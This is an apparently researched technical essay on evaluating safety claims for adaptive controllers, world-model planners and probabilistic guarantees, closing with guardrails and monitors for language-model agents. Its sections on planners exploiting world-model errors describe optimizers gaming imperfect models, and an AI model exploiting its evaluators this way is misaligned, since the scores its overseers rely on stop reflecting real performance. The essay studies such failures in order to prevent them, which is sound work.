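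The group also argues that its method applies to a broader class of systems than several linear designs, because it does not invert the desired dynamics, and that it covers various nonlinearities. This answers part of the critics' case, since the proof that the extra term dies out assumes constant parameters. But the cancellation does not depend on that assumption, because the plant's equation still gives u + f = x' + x when θx is replaced with any unknown function f(t, x). The fixed PI controller therefore responds to the same changing, nonlinear uncertainty, and fast learning only brings the L1 controller closer to the PI controller.

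The two camps nearly agree on the algebra. Hovakimyan and colleagues themselves give a form of their reference controller that contains no unknown parameter, and compare it with a disturbance observer, an established linear method that infers a disturbance from the plant's response and subtracts it. In *Filter Design for L1 Adaptive Output–Feedback Controller*, Kim, Kharisov and Hovakimyan call the two equivalent and use the connection to design better filters. In *Analysis of Linear L1 Adaptive Control Architectures for Aerospace Applications*, Pettersson, Åström and colleagues (2012) also found that some L1 loops are equivalent to linear systems. Pettersson and colleagues compared one such loop with ordinary state feedback plus integral action on a model of a fighter jet.

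Kharisov, Hovakimyan and Åström (2013), in *Comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers*, wrote that the loop is linear when controllers adapt only to an input disturbance, so "it may not be appropriate to call the controllers adaptive". They defended the special case as a good way to understand robustness. Ortega, Panteley and Bobtsov (2015), in *Comments on 'comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers'*, replied that calling the added filter a new architecture was specious.

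### What the flight tests can separate

The proponents also rely on flight tests. In *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues (2011) recreated the Rohrs experiment with a small unmanned aircraft. Lena Valavani, one of Rohrs's original co-authors, took part. A commercial autopilot made the aircraft turn at a commanded rate, and an adaptive controller adjusted the commands. The team used software to add extra dynamics after the autopilot loop, so that when the command oscillated at 1.6 radians per second, the measured response was its reverse.

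The standard adaptive controller and the L1 controller were matched with some care. Both had the same reference model and, in simulation, a delay margin of about 0.15 seconds. The flight results at 1.6 radians per second were as follows.

- The standard controller's parameters drifted, and it sent commands of more than 100 degrees per second.
- With e-modification the loop stayed stable, but the aircraft could not follow even the constant part of the reference.
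- With the L1 controller the loop stayed stable and the aircraft followed the constant part. It did not follow the oscillation, which was well above the filter's bandwidth of 0.6 radians per second.

In another flight, the team let the standard controller go unstable and then switched to the L1 controller, and the aircraft recovered in about 1.5 seconds. The flights are good evidence that the L1 loop works on a real aircraft, in turbulence, where an older adaptive controller fails. They cannot show whether learning was responsible, because every controller the team added to the autopilot was adaptive. Simply switching the adaptive controller off might also have led to the recovery, since the autopilot had flown stably by itself earlier in the same flight with the extra dynamics in place.

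The L1 controller in these flights estimated a single quantity, a disturbance. Until that estimate reaches its projection limits, every equation in the controller is linear with fixed coefficients, which is the case that Kharisov and colleagues hesitated to call adaptive. If the estimate keeps up with the true disturbance, the published settings reduce to

u = r - 0.4y + 0.6 × (running total of r - y)

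where r is the commanded turn rate and y the measured one. This is a PI controller with two fixed numbers. The Routh–Hurwitz criterion shows that it is stable with the team's fitted model of the aircraft and the extra dynamics. The fitted model describes only slow, gentle turns, so the calculation cannot replace a flight, but it identifies the controller that a further flight should have tested.

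The learning rate in these tests was 30,000. According to the published equations, the predictor and the learning rule together oscillate at about 212 radians per second. The flight computer took 100 steps per second, or about three per cycle, which supports the critics' concern about stiffness.

One simulation did include the autopilot alone. The team locked the left aileron at an angle of 6 degrees and later released it.

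| Controller | Recovery after the failure | After the aileron's release |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot alone | About 20 seconds | Not reported |
| Standard adaptive | About 20 seconds | Unstable |
| Standard with e-modification | About 35 seconds | Recovered in 50 seconds |
| L1 adaptive | 15 seconds | Recovered in 15 seconds |

The L1 controller avoids a failure that occurs with the standard adaptive controller, and it saves about five seconds compared with the autopilot alone. In an earlier test with control-surface failures, the aircraft would have gone unstable without the L1 controller. Dobrokhodov and colleagues explain in a footnote that they had detuned the autopilot for that test to show how well the L1 controller could restore performance.

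NASA's flights with a small-scale model of a transport aircraft were more demanding. According to the Q&A, the aircraft went beyond stall, its speed fell from 80 to 40 knots, and the pilot could still fly the specified tasks. The L1 controller was the main controller and used a single set of design parameters, so the result wasn't due to a separate autopilot. This is strong evidence that the complete design can handle large changes in an aircraft's behaviour. The Q&A gives no result for a fixed controller with the same bandwidth, so it doesn't show how much of the performance came from learning and how much from the filter.

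The original Rohrs example makes the missing comparison easy to do on paper. Hovakimyan and colleagues simulated an L1 controller with k = 5 and found that its signals stayed bounded for both of Rohrs's oscillating references. They also found that its response to steps of size 1, 2 and 3 scaled with the step, "despite the nonlinear nature of the adaptation laws". Every linear loop scales in this way. With fast learning, their settings approach the fixed controller

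u = -2.5y + 7.5 × (running total of r - y)

On Rohrs's plant, including the neglected dynamics, the loop's polynomial is

s⁴ + 31s³ + 259s² + 1374s + 3435

which passes the Routh–Hurwitz test. A stable linear loop stays bounded under any bounded reference and disturbance, so this PI controller passes every one of Rohrs's tests. It remains stable if the plant's gain is up to about 4.4 times the assumed value.

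### Where the method stands

Most of the papers in the dispute date from 2011 to 2015, and engineers have continued to use the method. In *Robust Adaptive Control of Aerial Vehicles under Significant Model Uncertainty*, Tittus puts an L1 controller in an inner loop and adds a standard adaptive controller around it. This design restores the tracking lost to the filter, but it also adds a second adaptive loop whose own assumptions need checking.

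The L1 design can have a calculable delay margin and predictable transients, as its proponents say, but the critics are right that in the basic design these properties come from the filter and the fixed controller it creates. The critics have not shown that the L1 controller is unsafe, or that it flies worse than the PI controller. The predictor may also have practical advantages that the algebra doesn't include, such as smoothing sensor noise. Choosing the best filter was still an open problem, according to the group's own Q&A.

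### Name the price and choose the baseline

A reader can find what a guarantee gave up by comparing the new theorem with the one for the unmodified system and looking for missing results. Leakage and the L1 filter both lose the guarantee of zero tracking error. The tradeoff may also be an extra condition, such as a known range for θ, or a worse test result, such as the accuracy a neural network loses when it is trained for certification.

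A reviewer can find out what produced the result by building the simplest system that could pass the same test and giving it the same information and as much tuning. If the claim is that learning produced the result, the reviewer can freeze the learned parameters or remove the learning rule while keeping the filters and limits. A deliberately weakened autopilot or an adaptive controller with an extreme learning rate is a poor baseline, because almost any reasonable design would beat it.

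The test must also include cases where the two systems should perform differently. Suppose an engineer has set k = 10 and the plant turns out to be x' = 12x + u. The fixed PI controller fails because k is below 12. The L1 controller also fails, because no value of its estimate can stabilise the loop. The simple adaptive controller with k' = x² succeeds because its gain keeps rising until it is large enough. Learning clearly deserves the credit for stabilising this plant, but it lets an initial deviation of 1 grow to about 12 first.

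## Check that the model stays valid once the system acts on it

Adaptive controllers adjust their gains continuously. In iterative identification and control, engineers instead run the plant under a fixed controller, fit a model to the recorded data, design a better controller for that model, connect it and repeat. Some loops became unstable after a redesign, even though the gains stayed fixed while the plant ran and the engineer could compare the model with the data before each change. *Challenges of adaptive control* lists this instability among the field's historical difficulties, alongside bursting and the Rohrs counterexample.

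### A model that fits under one controller only

Anderson explains the problem with two plants:

P1 = 1/(s + 1) and P2 = 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1))

(The formula for P2 in his paper appears to contain a misprint. This version gives the behaviour he describes.)

Let P2 be the real plant and P1 the engineer's model of it. If the command steps from 0 to 1, both outputs rise smoothly to 1 and never differ by more than 0.08. With slightly noisy data, most engineers would accept P1.

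Now connect the controller u = K(r - y), where r is the target, and set K to 100. With P1 the loop's polynomial is s + 101, so the output settles within about 0.05 seconds and does not overshoot. With P2 the polynomial is

s² + 11s + 1010

and the output overshoots its final value by nearly 58 per cent, then oscillates for most of a second.

A much smaller lag can make the loop unstable. Multiplying P2 by 1/(0.01s + 1) changes its response to the step by less than 0.01, but the polynomial becomes

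0.001s³ + 0.111s² + 1.11s + 1 + K

By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, the loop is then stable only if 0.111 × 1.11 exceeds 0.001(1 + K), so it is unstable for any gain K above about 122. With P1, the loop is stable at every positive gain.

The original test was too slow to reveal the missing lags. A gain of 100 makes the loop respond at around 100 radians per second, and at that frequency the factor 1/(0.1s + 1) cuts the signal to a tenth and delays it by 84 degrees. So whether a model is accurate enough depends on the controller. Two models that behave very differently without control can also behave almost identically with it. After a disturbance, the output of 1/(s + 1) settles on its own while that of 1/(s - 1) grows without limit, but at a gain of 100 their closed-loop polynomials are s + 101 and s + 99.

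Designing from the model makes the problem worse. In P1, the loop's response time is 1/(1 + K), so raising the gain always appears to improve it. An engineer or a program searching for the fastest response will therefore keep raising the gain, and the highest gains look attractive because P1 omits the lags.

### Switching among several models

One alternative is to keep a family of models, each with a controller designed for it. A supervising program compares the models' recent predictions with the measurements and switches to the controller for the model that predicted best. Such a system can respond to a sudden change in the plant by switching directly to a suitable controller. *Multiple Model Adaptive Control. Part 2* (Hespanha, Liberzon and colleagues) compares two switching rules for linear plants with large modelling errors.

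The supervisor can also switch to a destabilizing controller. Suppose the real plant is P2 with the extra lag, and the family contains P1 paired with a gain of 200. While a cautious controller tracks a slow target, P1 predicts the output well, so the supervisor connects the gain of 200, which makes the loop unstable. The growing oscillation soon shows that P1 is wrong, but only after the switch. Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon, in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, note that a destabilizing switch is most likely when the new controller is very different from the one it replaces.

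### Testing a controller before connecting it

Unfalsified control, the method that Dehghani and colleagues examine, tries to avoid the problem by doing without models. The algorithm records the commands u and the outputs y. For each candidate gain C, it calculates the target signal that would have produced exactly this record if C had been connected:

fictitious target = u/C + y

It then scores each candidate by roughly this ratio, where the energy of a signal is the integral of its square:

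(energy of u + energy of the tracking error) / energy of the fictitious target

The algorithm connects the candidate controller with the lowest score to the plant. Proponents proved that if at least one candidate stabilizes the plant, the algorithm settles on a stabilizing controller after finitely many switches. In *Overview of Adaptive Control*, Stefanovic and Safonov (2011) present their work as a solution to "the long standing problem of model mismatch instability".

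Dehghani and colleagues tested the algorithm on the plant 1/(s - 1) with two candidate gains, 2 and 0.5, of which only 2 makes the loop stable. They started with a gain of 2 and the target sin t. After five seconds, the algorithm switched the gain to 0.5.

A short calculation shows why. Under the gain of 2, the output settles at sin t - cos t and the command at 2 cos t. The fictitious target for the gain of 0.5 is then sin t + 3 cos t. The scores approach 5 for the stabilizing gain and 2 for the destabilizing one. An unstable loop can produce a well-behaved record if the target never excites the instability, and the fictitious target, which differs from the actual one, is by construction such a signal.

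The theorem still held, because the algorithm eventually returned to the gain of 2 and stayed there. But when the plant started from a state of 10, the destabilizing gain remained connected for 20 seconds and the command rose above 7,400. Allowing more frequent switches did not reliably reduce the time spent on the wrong gain. From a starting state of zero, that time was 5 seconds when switches had to be at least 5 seconds apart, 7 seconds when the minimum was 1 second, and 2.5 seconds when it was 0.1 seconds. The number of switches rose from two to four to six. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that no single limit on the number of switches, or on the time spent with a destabilizing controller, covers all starting states and switching intervals. Like the boundedness theorems, this theorem guarantees a finite number but doesn't give it in advance.

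### Small changes, and knowing when to stop

Anderson and Gevers propose limiting how far the controller may change in each round. They measure the change with the Vinnicombe metric, a distance based on how differently two systems can behave inside a loop. For an increase from a constant gain K to K', the new loop is certain to be stable if

(K' - K)/√(1 + K'²) < m

where m is the smallest value, over all frequencies, of |1 + KP|/√(1 + |P|²), and P is the real plant's response.

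For P2 with the extra lag, m is about 0.67 at a gain of 10, so the rule allows an increase to about 30. Recalculating m at 30 allows an increase to about 50, and recalculating it at 50 allows about 67. The steps shrink as the gain approaches the loop's limit of 122. The rule never allows a step past that limit, so it rules out a jump from 10 to 200.

This takes several rounds of experiments instead of the one the engineer had hoped for. In each round, the engineer also has to measure m on the real plant, including at frequencies that the current controller hardly excites. Calculating m from P1 instead gives a value of 1, and the rule then permits any increase, so it gives no protection when P1 is wrong.

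The target may also be out of reach, as in the Rohrs example, and according to *Challenges of adaptive control* any adaptive algorithm has to deal with that possibility. An algorithm can report failure when the permitted steps become too small to be useful, or when every candidate's score exceeds a preset level. The operator then has to accept a slower response or pay for a new design. The report can also be wrong, because it covers only the candidates tried and a controller of another form might succeed. In the example of Dehghani and colleagues, a preset level of 4 would have rejected the stabilizing gain and kept the destabilizing one.

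### Planners that exploit learned models

Machine-learning researchers now do something similar with neural networks. They train a network, called a world model, to predict what follows each action. (Guaranteed-safe AI proposals use the same term for their mathematical description of the world.) They then either run a planner that searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome, or use the predictions to train a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each situation. In both cases an optimizer searches for whatever scores best in the model, as the engineer did with P1.

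*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment. P1 is exploitable because it ranks a gain of 200 above a gain of 50. The paper proves that, for environments with finitely many states and actions, exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. If the set includes all small variations of some randomized policy, a model escapes exploitation only by ranking every pair of policies correctly, apart from trivial cases. The theorem shows that a wrongly ranked pair exists, but not that an optimizer will find it or that the mistake will be serious. The paper also proves that a weaker property can be guaranteed if the policy plans only a limited distance ahead.

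Experiments are needed to measure how much damage a planner does in practice by exploiting its model's errors. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied a planner for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The planner improved its actions in up to 90 small steps, each chosen to reduce the predicted distance to a goal. The team then executed the plans from 720 saved states, exactly matching the states the model had started from. The real error, measured in the model's internal representation, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and was 23.4 after 90. Meanwhile, the gap between real and predicted error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7, so most of the later search improved only the prediction.

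The team then tested whether the model could rank plans. At each of 300 states, they executed eight action sequences recorded in the training data and eight plans produced by the long search, then compared the predicted order within each set with the real one. The rank correlation was 0.41 for the recorded sequences and -0.03 for the search's plans. Among the search's plans, the model picked the best of the eight 12 per cent of the time, slightly less than chance. Testing the same network only on recorded behaviour would not have revealed this failure.

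Liu and colleagues' remedy resembles the small controller changes above. A second network, trained on recorded trajectories, proposes plans. The world model picks among them after at most a few improvement steps, with a penalty for moving far from the proposal. Over three separately trained models, success rose from 67.6 per cent with the original planner to 89.1 per cent with five steps. In a test on one model, success was 94.7 per cent with two steps and 90.7 per cent with twenty. *Back on Track* (2026) also centres its search on the actions of an existing policy, and reports that this reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it.

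### Does retraining the model help?

An obvious response is to run the planner, record what actually happens and retrain the model on the result. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) tests this in three simulated tasks. It also tests adversarial training, which slightly alters the recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the prediction error, then trains the model on the altered examples. The table shows success rates in per cent. The first three columns are for a planner that follows the model's gradient, and the last is for one that samples many plans and keeps the best.

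| Task | Original model | Retrained on planner's trajectories | Adversarial training | Original model, sampling planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Getting past a wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |

Retraining on the planner's own trajectories helped in only one task, and in the maze it did not close the gap between predicted and real results. Agrawal and colleagues infer that missing data was not the main cause. Adversarial training made predictions vary more smoothly with the actions, leaving fewer false optima for the planner to find. The sampling planner had almost no gap even with the original model. So a validation result also depends on the search method, and changing the planner can invalidate it.

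Retraining did help in a different setting. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a neural network to improve plans for a simulated robot arm that moves a cube. The world model had learned to predict that the cube would attach itself to the arm even when the grasp missed, and the planner used these "magic" grasps. The researchers collected the planner's failures, used them to correct the model, and retrained the planner. The success rate rose from 92.7 to 95.0 per cent with one type of world model and from 85.3 to 93.3 per cent with another, on a task where doing nothing succeeds 56 per cent of the time. They say that the planner still exploits the model to some extent and that they cannot predict when this will recur.

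Some planners show little sign of the problem. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one simulated task, and suggests that planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step kept errors from building up. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on a navigation task. All were too optimistic by nearly the same amount (2.05 to 2.19 at the shortest horizon), and the paper's combination of gradient and sampling methods exploited the model no more than sampling alone. Exploitation therefore needs to be measured for each combination of model and planner.

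### Penalizing uncertainty

If a model could tell where its predictions were unreliable, the optimizer could avoid those places. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, tested this on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. They trained five prediction networks on recorded data and used the variance of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. The policy then learned from the model's predictions with a modified reward:

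reward - λ × uncertainty

With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the model, but the robot collided with things or failed to walk under the evaluation dynamics. It walked well with λ at 1.0 and mostly stood still at 2.0 or above. In a separate experiment, the team trained a policy entirely on data from the physical robot and ran it successfully on the hardware.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model Training* (2026) repeated the method with its own model and found the same trade-off. A larger penalty narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated returns but reduced the imagined reward. The right penalty setting produces a usable policy, but the imagined reward cannot be used to find that setting, because it was highest for the policies that failed. Evaluating the policies outside the model separated the good setting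 from the bad ones. Li, Krause and Hutter acknowledge that the penalty may need tuning for each task.

The method also assumes that the networks disagree where they are wrong. If five engineers each fitted a first-order model to slow data from Anderson's plant, their models would be nearly identical and would make nearly the same wrong prediction about a gain of 200. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a popular type of world model that predicts images through a compressed internal state. Over long predictions, the internal state drifted towards regions well covered by the training data, where the networks disagreed less even as their predictions moved further from the real environment. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) compared seventeen existing measures of uncertainty with one learned from experience, and reports that the existing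 measures barely moved or moved the wrong way when the environment changed.

### Whose behaviour was the model tested on?

When a safety claim relies on a model, a reader should ask which policy was in control when the validation data were recorded. If it was the policy to be deployed, the data cover the situations that policy creates, or at least those that arose during the test. If it was an earlier policy or a human operator, the data only measure the model's accuracy around that behaviour, and someone still has to show that the new policy stays close to it. Statistical guarantees have a similar problem when the deployed system changes the data it receives.

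The recordings should include failures. *VLAW* (2026) attributes over-optimistic robot models to training data dominated by successful demonstrations. It proposes running the current policy on the real robot and training the model on both the policy's successes and failures. Developers also need such data when they use a world model to evaluate a finished policy. *ProWorld* (2026) warns that falsely predicted interactions can inflate the estimated success rate.

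Low average prediction error is not enough either. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a model can predict the average next observation well and still rank candidate actions incorrectly. A useful report would compare predicted and real outcomes for the plans the final optimizer chose, and repeat the comparison whenever developers retrain the policy or change the planner.

The best evidence about a new policy comes from running it, which is the step the proof was meant to make safe. Engineers can reduce the risk by running it first at low speed or in a simulator that was not used in the design, with a known stable controller ready to take over. They can also change the policy in steps small enough that the last measurements still apply. For Anderson's plant, that means raising the gain from 10 to 30 and measuring again before raising it to 50.

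## Ask what a probabilistic guarantee is a probability of

Designers of learning systems can seldom rule out every failure, so they often promise only that a system is "safe with probability at least 1 - δ", where δ is a small number. This promise has no definite meaning until someone specifies the sample space, which is the set of possibilities the probability ranges over. For a delivery robot that has learned when to brake, with δ = 0.01, the promise could mean any of the following.

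- Over training samples: if many teams each collected their own data and trained a robot, 99 per cent of the robots would be safe. The others would stay unsafe for as long as they ran.
- Over noise: this particular robot stays safe under 99 per cent of the sensor errors that chance might produce.
- Over deployment inputs: the robot brakes safely in 99 per cent of the situations it meets. It might still fail at every glass door.
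- Over a prior belief: somebody who started with certain beliefs about the world, and updated them on the evidence, would be 99 per cent sure that the robot is safe. Somebody who started elsewhere might not be.

Some theorems combine two of these. In others, the probability covers only one step of the calculation. For example, randomized smoothing certifies a classifier using random samples, and its confidence level concerns the drawing of those samples.

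### Safe Bayesian optimization

Engineers often tune a controller by trying settings on the real machine. Bayesian optimization reduces the number of trials by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to choose the next setting. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that did this on physical hardware. Safe Bayesian optimization tries only settings that the model predicts are safe.

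The best-known algorithm of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Let f(x) be the unknown performance of the machine at setting x, and h the lowest acceptable performance. The engineer supplies at least one setting known to be safe and the Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which performance can change between settings. A Gaussian process models f, giving each setting a predicted performance μ and a standard deviation σ. Each round has four steps.

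1. For every setting, calculate the interval μ ± √β · σ. The multiplier √β decides how cautious the algorithm is.
2. Take a setting already declared safe and the lower end of its interval. Declare a second setting safe if that lower end, minus L times the distance between the two settings, is still at least h.
3. Among the safe settings that might be the best, or might help to enlarge the safe set, try the most uncertain one.
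4. Add the noisy result to the data and update the model.

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 - δ, every setting the algorithm ever tries is safe. The function f is fixed and the probability is over the measurement noise. The guarantee also covers the whole run, however long. Both features make this a strong theorem, but it requires a particular multiplier:

β = 2B + 300γ · (log(t/δ))³

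Here t is the round, γ measures how much t measurements could reveal about f, and B is an upper bound on the squared norm of f. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 1, the second term alone extends the interval 171 standard deviations to each side in the first round. With intervals that wide, the algorithm would hardly ever leave its starting point.

Later work produced much smaller multipliers. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend one that replaces √β with

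B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) - 2 ln δ)

where B now bounds the norm itself. R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance that the model assumes, and K is a table of how similar the settings tried so far are to one another. A computer can evaluate everything in this formula once somebody supplies R and B. Engineers usually have some idea of the noise, so the difficulty is B.

### A constant that engineers cannot supply

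The norm measures how sharply a function varies relative to a kernel, which is a formula for how similar the performance at two settings should be. Suppose a function equals 1 at one setting and -1 at another. If the kernel gives the two settings a similarity of 0, meaning they are unrelated, the smallest possible norm is about 1.4. It rises to about 4.5 at a similarity of 0.9 and about 14 at 0.99.

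These figures are only minimums, because the function could have a deep, narrow dip between the two settings that the measurements missed. Safety requires an overestimate of the norm, but Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) point out in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that finite data usually give only an underestimate.

Narrow dips can occur in control. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose deviation is multiplied by *a* at every step. After 100,000 steps, a deviation of 1 has shrunk to about 0.00005 if *a* is 0.9999 and has grown to about 22,000 if *a* is 1.0001. Performance drops sharply where the system becomes unsafe, so the settings that make the norm large are ones the algorithm must never try.

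As far as Fiedler and colleagues could find, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theorem's multiplier with a guess. Published studies used a constant of 2, 3 or 4. A multiplier of 2 is familiar because two standard deviations cover about 95 per cent of a normal distribution. But that percentage applies to functions drawn at random from the model and checked at one setting, whereas the theorem concerns one fixed function at every setting in every round.

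To see whether the guess mattered, they built an artificial function and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times with fresh noise.

| Multiplier | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with the norm understated as 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Formula with the true norm, δ = 0.01 | 0 |

The middle row matters most for judging a safety claim. The algorithm used a valid formula and came with a guarantee of at most 1 per cent unsafe runs, but one wrong input raised the rate to 13 per cent.

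All three rows come from a single function, so they show that failures can happen but not how common they are in real applications. In a broader test, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions of norm 10 and checked whether each stayed inside the interval given by the constant 2. On average, a function left the interval in 27 per cent of data sets, but the rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. According to the paper's description, the data covered only a quarter of the range checked, so some of these failures may have occurred far from any measurement, where SafeOpt would have been slow to explore. Fiedler and colleagues accept that fixed constants have worked in reported experiments, but they object that the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover those experiments, though it seems to.

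Overestimating a function's norm can make SafeOpt too conservative. Tokmak and colleagues ran it on a function of norm 5. With an assumed norm of 1, it tried unsafe settings, and with 25, it ran out of trials before finding the optimum.

### What could replace the norm

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO, which takes safety away from the statistical model altogether. It declares a setting safe if

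measured performance - E - L · distance ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. If the machine scores 5, E is 0.5, L is 2 and h is 0, every setting within a distance of 2.25 is safe. No probability appears in this guarantee. The model still suggests which safe settings to try, but a bad model can only waste trials. LoSBO has no theorem saying that it will explore well, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that there are cases where it does not.

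The safety proof now depends on L and E. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that this is an improvement because engineers can derive a maximum slope from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, but have no established way to derive a norm. This is fair, but the cliff between 0.9999 and 1.0001 gives the function an enormous slope as well as an enormous norm. If L should have been 3 in the example above, a setting that LoSBO declares safe could score -2.25.

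Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate the norm while the algorithm runs. They generate 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, and choose a value that exceeds nearly all of their norms. Their safety theorem states that, with confidence 1 - κ, the whole run is safe with probability at least (1 - γ)(1 - δ), where γ here is the allowed chance of underestimating the norm. Their experiments used κ = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. At 99 per cent confidence, this guarantees a safe run with probability at least 89.1 per cent, rather than the 99 per cent an engineer would expect from reading δ alone.

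The theorem also assumes that the norm of the real function is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated ones. Tokmak and colleagues concede that "we essentially are in the Bayesian setting". The guarantee therefore depends partly on a prior belief about which functions occur in practice, and that belief comes from the recipe for the random functions. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm twice, well within the 10 per cent allowed. But the team built those functions in much the same way as the random ones, so the test could not show what happens when the belief is wrong. One run on a real pendulum stayed safe for all 30 trials. This is encouraging, but a single safe run would be unsurprising even if the true rate of safe runs were well below 89 per cent.

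Wenzel and colleagues infer the norm from how fast an approximation improves as the measurements become denser. Their method needs noiseless measurements and the ability to measure anywhere safely, which an engineer tuning a dangerous machine lacks. They write that "no general solution exists so far". Newer work often still assumes a known bound on the norm. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, assumes one for the difference between the real dynamics and a prior model.

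### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no norm and no statistical model of the system. It turns past errors into a limit on the next one. Suppose a robot's camera estimates the distance to a wall, and engineers have recorded how far the estimate was too large on n occasions. Choose δ, and let k be (n + 1)(1 - δ), rounded up. The coverage statement is:

**the next error is at most the k-th smallest recorded error, with probability at least 1 - δ**

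With 19 recorded errors and δ = 0.1, k is 18. If the 18th smallest error is 0.3 metres, a robot that allows an extra 0.3 metres is protected with probability at least 90 per cent.

If the 20 errors, 19 recorded and one new, are equally likely to have arrived in any order, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 20. It exceeds the 18th smallest recorded error only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2 in 20. The condition that every order is equally likely is called exchangeability, and independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy it.

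The 90 per cent is an average over both the recorded errors and the new one. An engineer has only one set of recordings, which may be unlucky. With 19 independent recordings, the limit has about an 8 per cent chance of covering fewer than 80 per cent of future errors. With 999, the coverage almost certainly lies between 87 and 93 per cent. The 90 per cent is also an average over situations. If one wall in ten is glass and the camera misjudges only glass, the limit can cover 90 per cent of errors overall and still fail at every glass wall.

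A small δ requires a lot of data. If δ = 0.0001 and there are fewer than 9,999 recordings, k exceeds n, so there is no k-th smallest error to use.

A system that acts on its own predictions can break exchangeability. Suppose the robot faces ten equally wide corridors and picks the one that looks widest. Each width estimate has an independent 10 per cent chance of being more than 0.3 metres too large. The robot favours overestimates, so the chance that the chosen corridor's estimate is this far off is 1 - 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The camera and the corridors haven't changed since the engineers recorded the errors, but the planner selects the inputs on which the camera is wrong, just as the planners in the previous section selected the plans on which their models were wrong.

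The environment can also change. Li and colleagues point out that monitors based on conformal prediction rely on the distribution not shifting. Some extensions allow a limited departure from exchangeability and weaken the guarantee in proportion, but someone then has to quantify the departure. Checking coverage during operation would help if the robot could learn the true distances. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, points out that monitors usually lack this ground truth.

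### A bound on harm from a Bayesian posterior

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues make the role of prior belief explicit. They propose a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action would cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The estimate is based on many theories of how the world works. Each theory has a prior weight, which is updated on the evidence using Bayes' rule to give a posterior weight. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the aim is to bound the probability of harm under the true one.

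One of their results does not require independent observations. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory. The data may happen to favour false theories for a while, but they are unlikely to do so strongly. With probability at least 1 - δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δw, however long the data run. It follows that

probability of harm ≤ largest value of (posterior weight × predicted harm) / (δw)

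where the largest value is taken over all the theories. The true theory is one of them, so its own product of posterior weight and predicted harm cannot exceed the largest, and dividing by a number no greater than its posterior weight gives the bound.

Suppose δ is 0.01 and w is 0.001, so δw is 0.00001. To show that an action has less than one chance in a thousand of causing harm, every theory's product must be below one in a hundred million. A single theory that predicts certain disaster blocks the action unless the evidence has reduced its weight below that level. If w is a thousand times smaller, the requirement is a thousand times stricter.

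The theorem requires the true theory to be among those considered, with a prior weight w above zero. If it is missing, w is zero and the bound gives no information. Even if it is present, the designer has to choose a value for w without knowing which theory is true, and too high a value makes the bound invalid. An engineer guessing a norm is in the same position. The guarantee does have a clear sample space: the data that the true theory might generate.

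Bengio and colleagues present the work as a step towards a guardrail and list open problems. The guardrail may be too cautious, since harmless actions may look dangerous under some theory that the data haven't excluded. Also, no one can calculate exact posterior weights over a rich set of theories. A real guardrail would have to approximate them, perhaps with a neural network, and the theorem does not cover the approximation error. "Harm" must also be an event that every theory can assign a probability to.

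### Language-model agents

In 2025 and 2026 researchers began to propose probabilistic guarantees for agents built on language models. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes several. One, Agent Behavioral Contracts, requires that an agent follow a rule with probability at least p, at a stated confidence, over windows of k steps, which at least specifies a horizon. Another, Pro2Guard, learns a Markov chain from the agent's behaviour and uses it to estimate the risk of reaching a forbidden state, with a guarantee on the estimate's accuracy. In a Markov chain the next step depends only on the current state, but a language model's next step can depend on everything in its context. How well the guarantee transfers to the agent therefore depends on how much of that context the chosen states capture.

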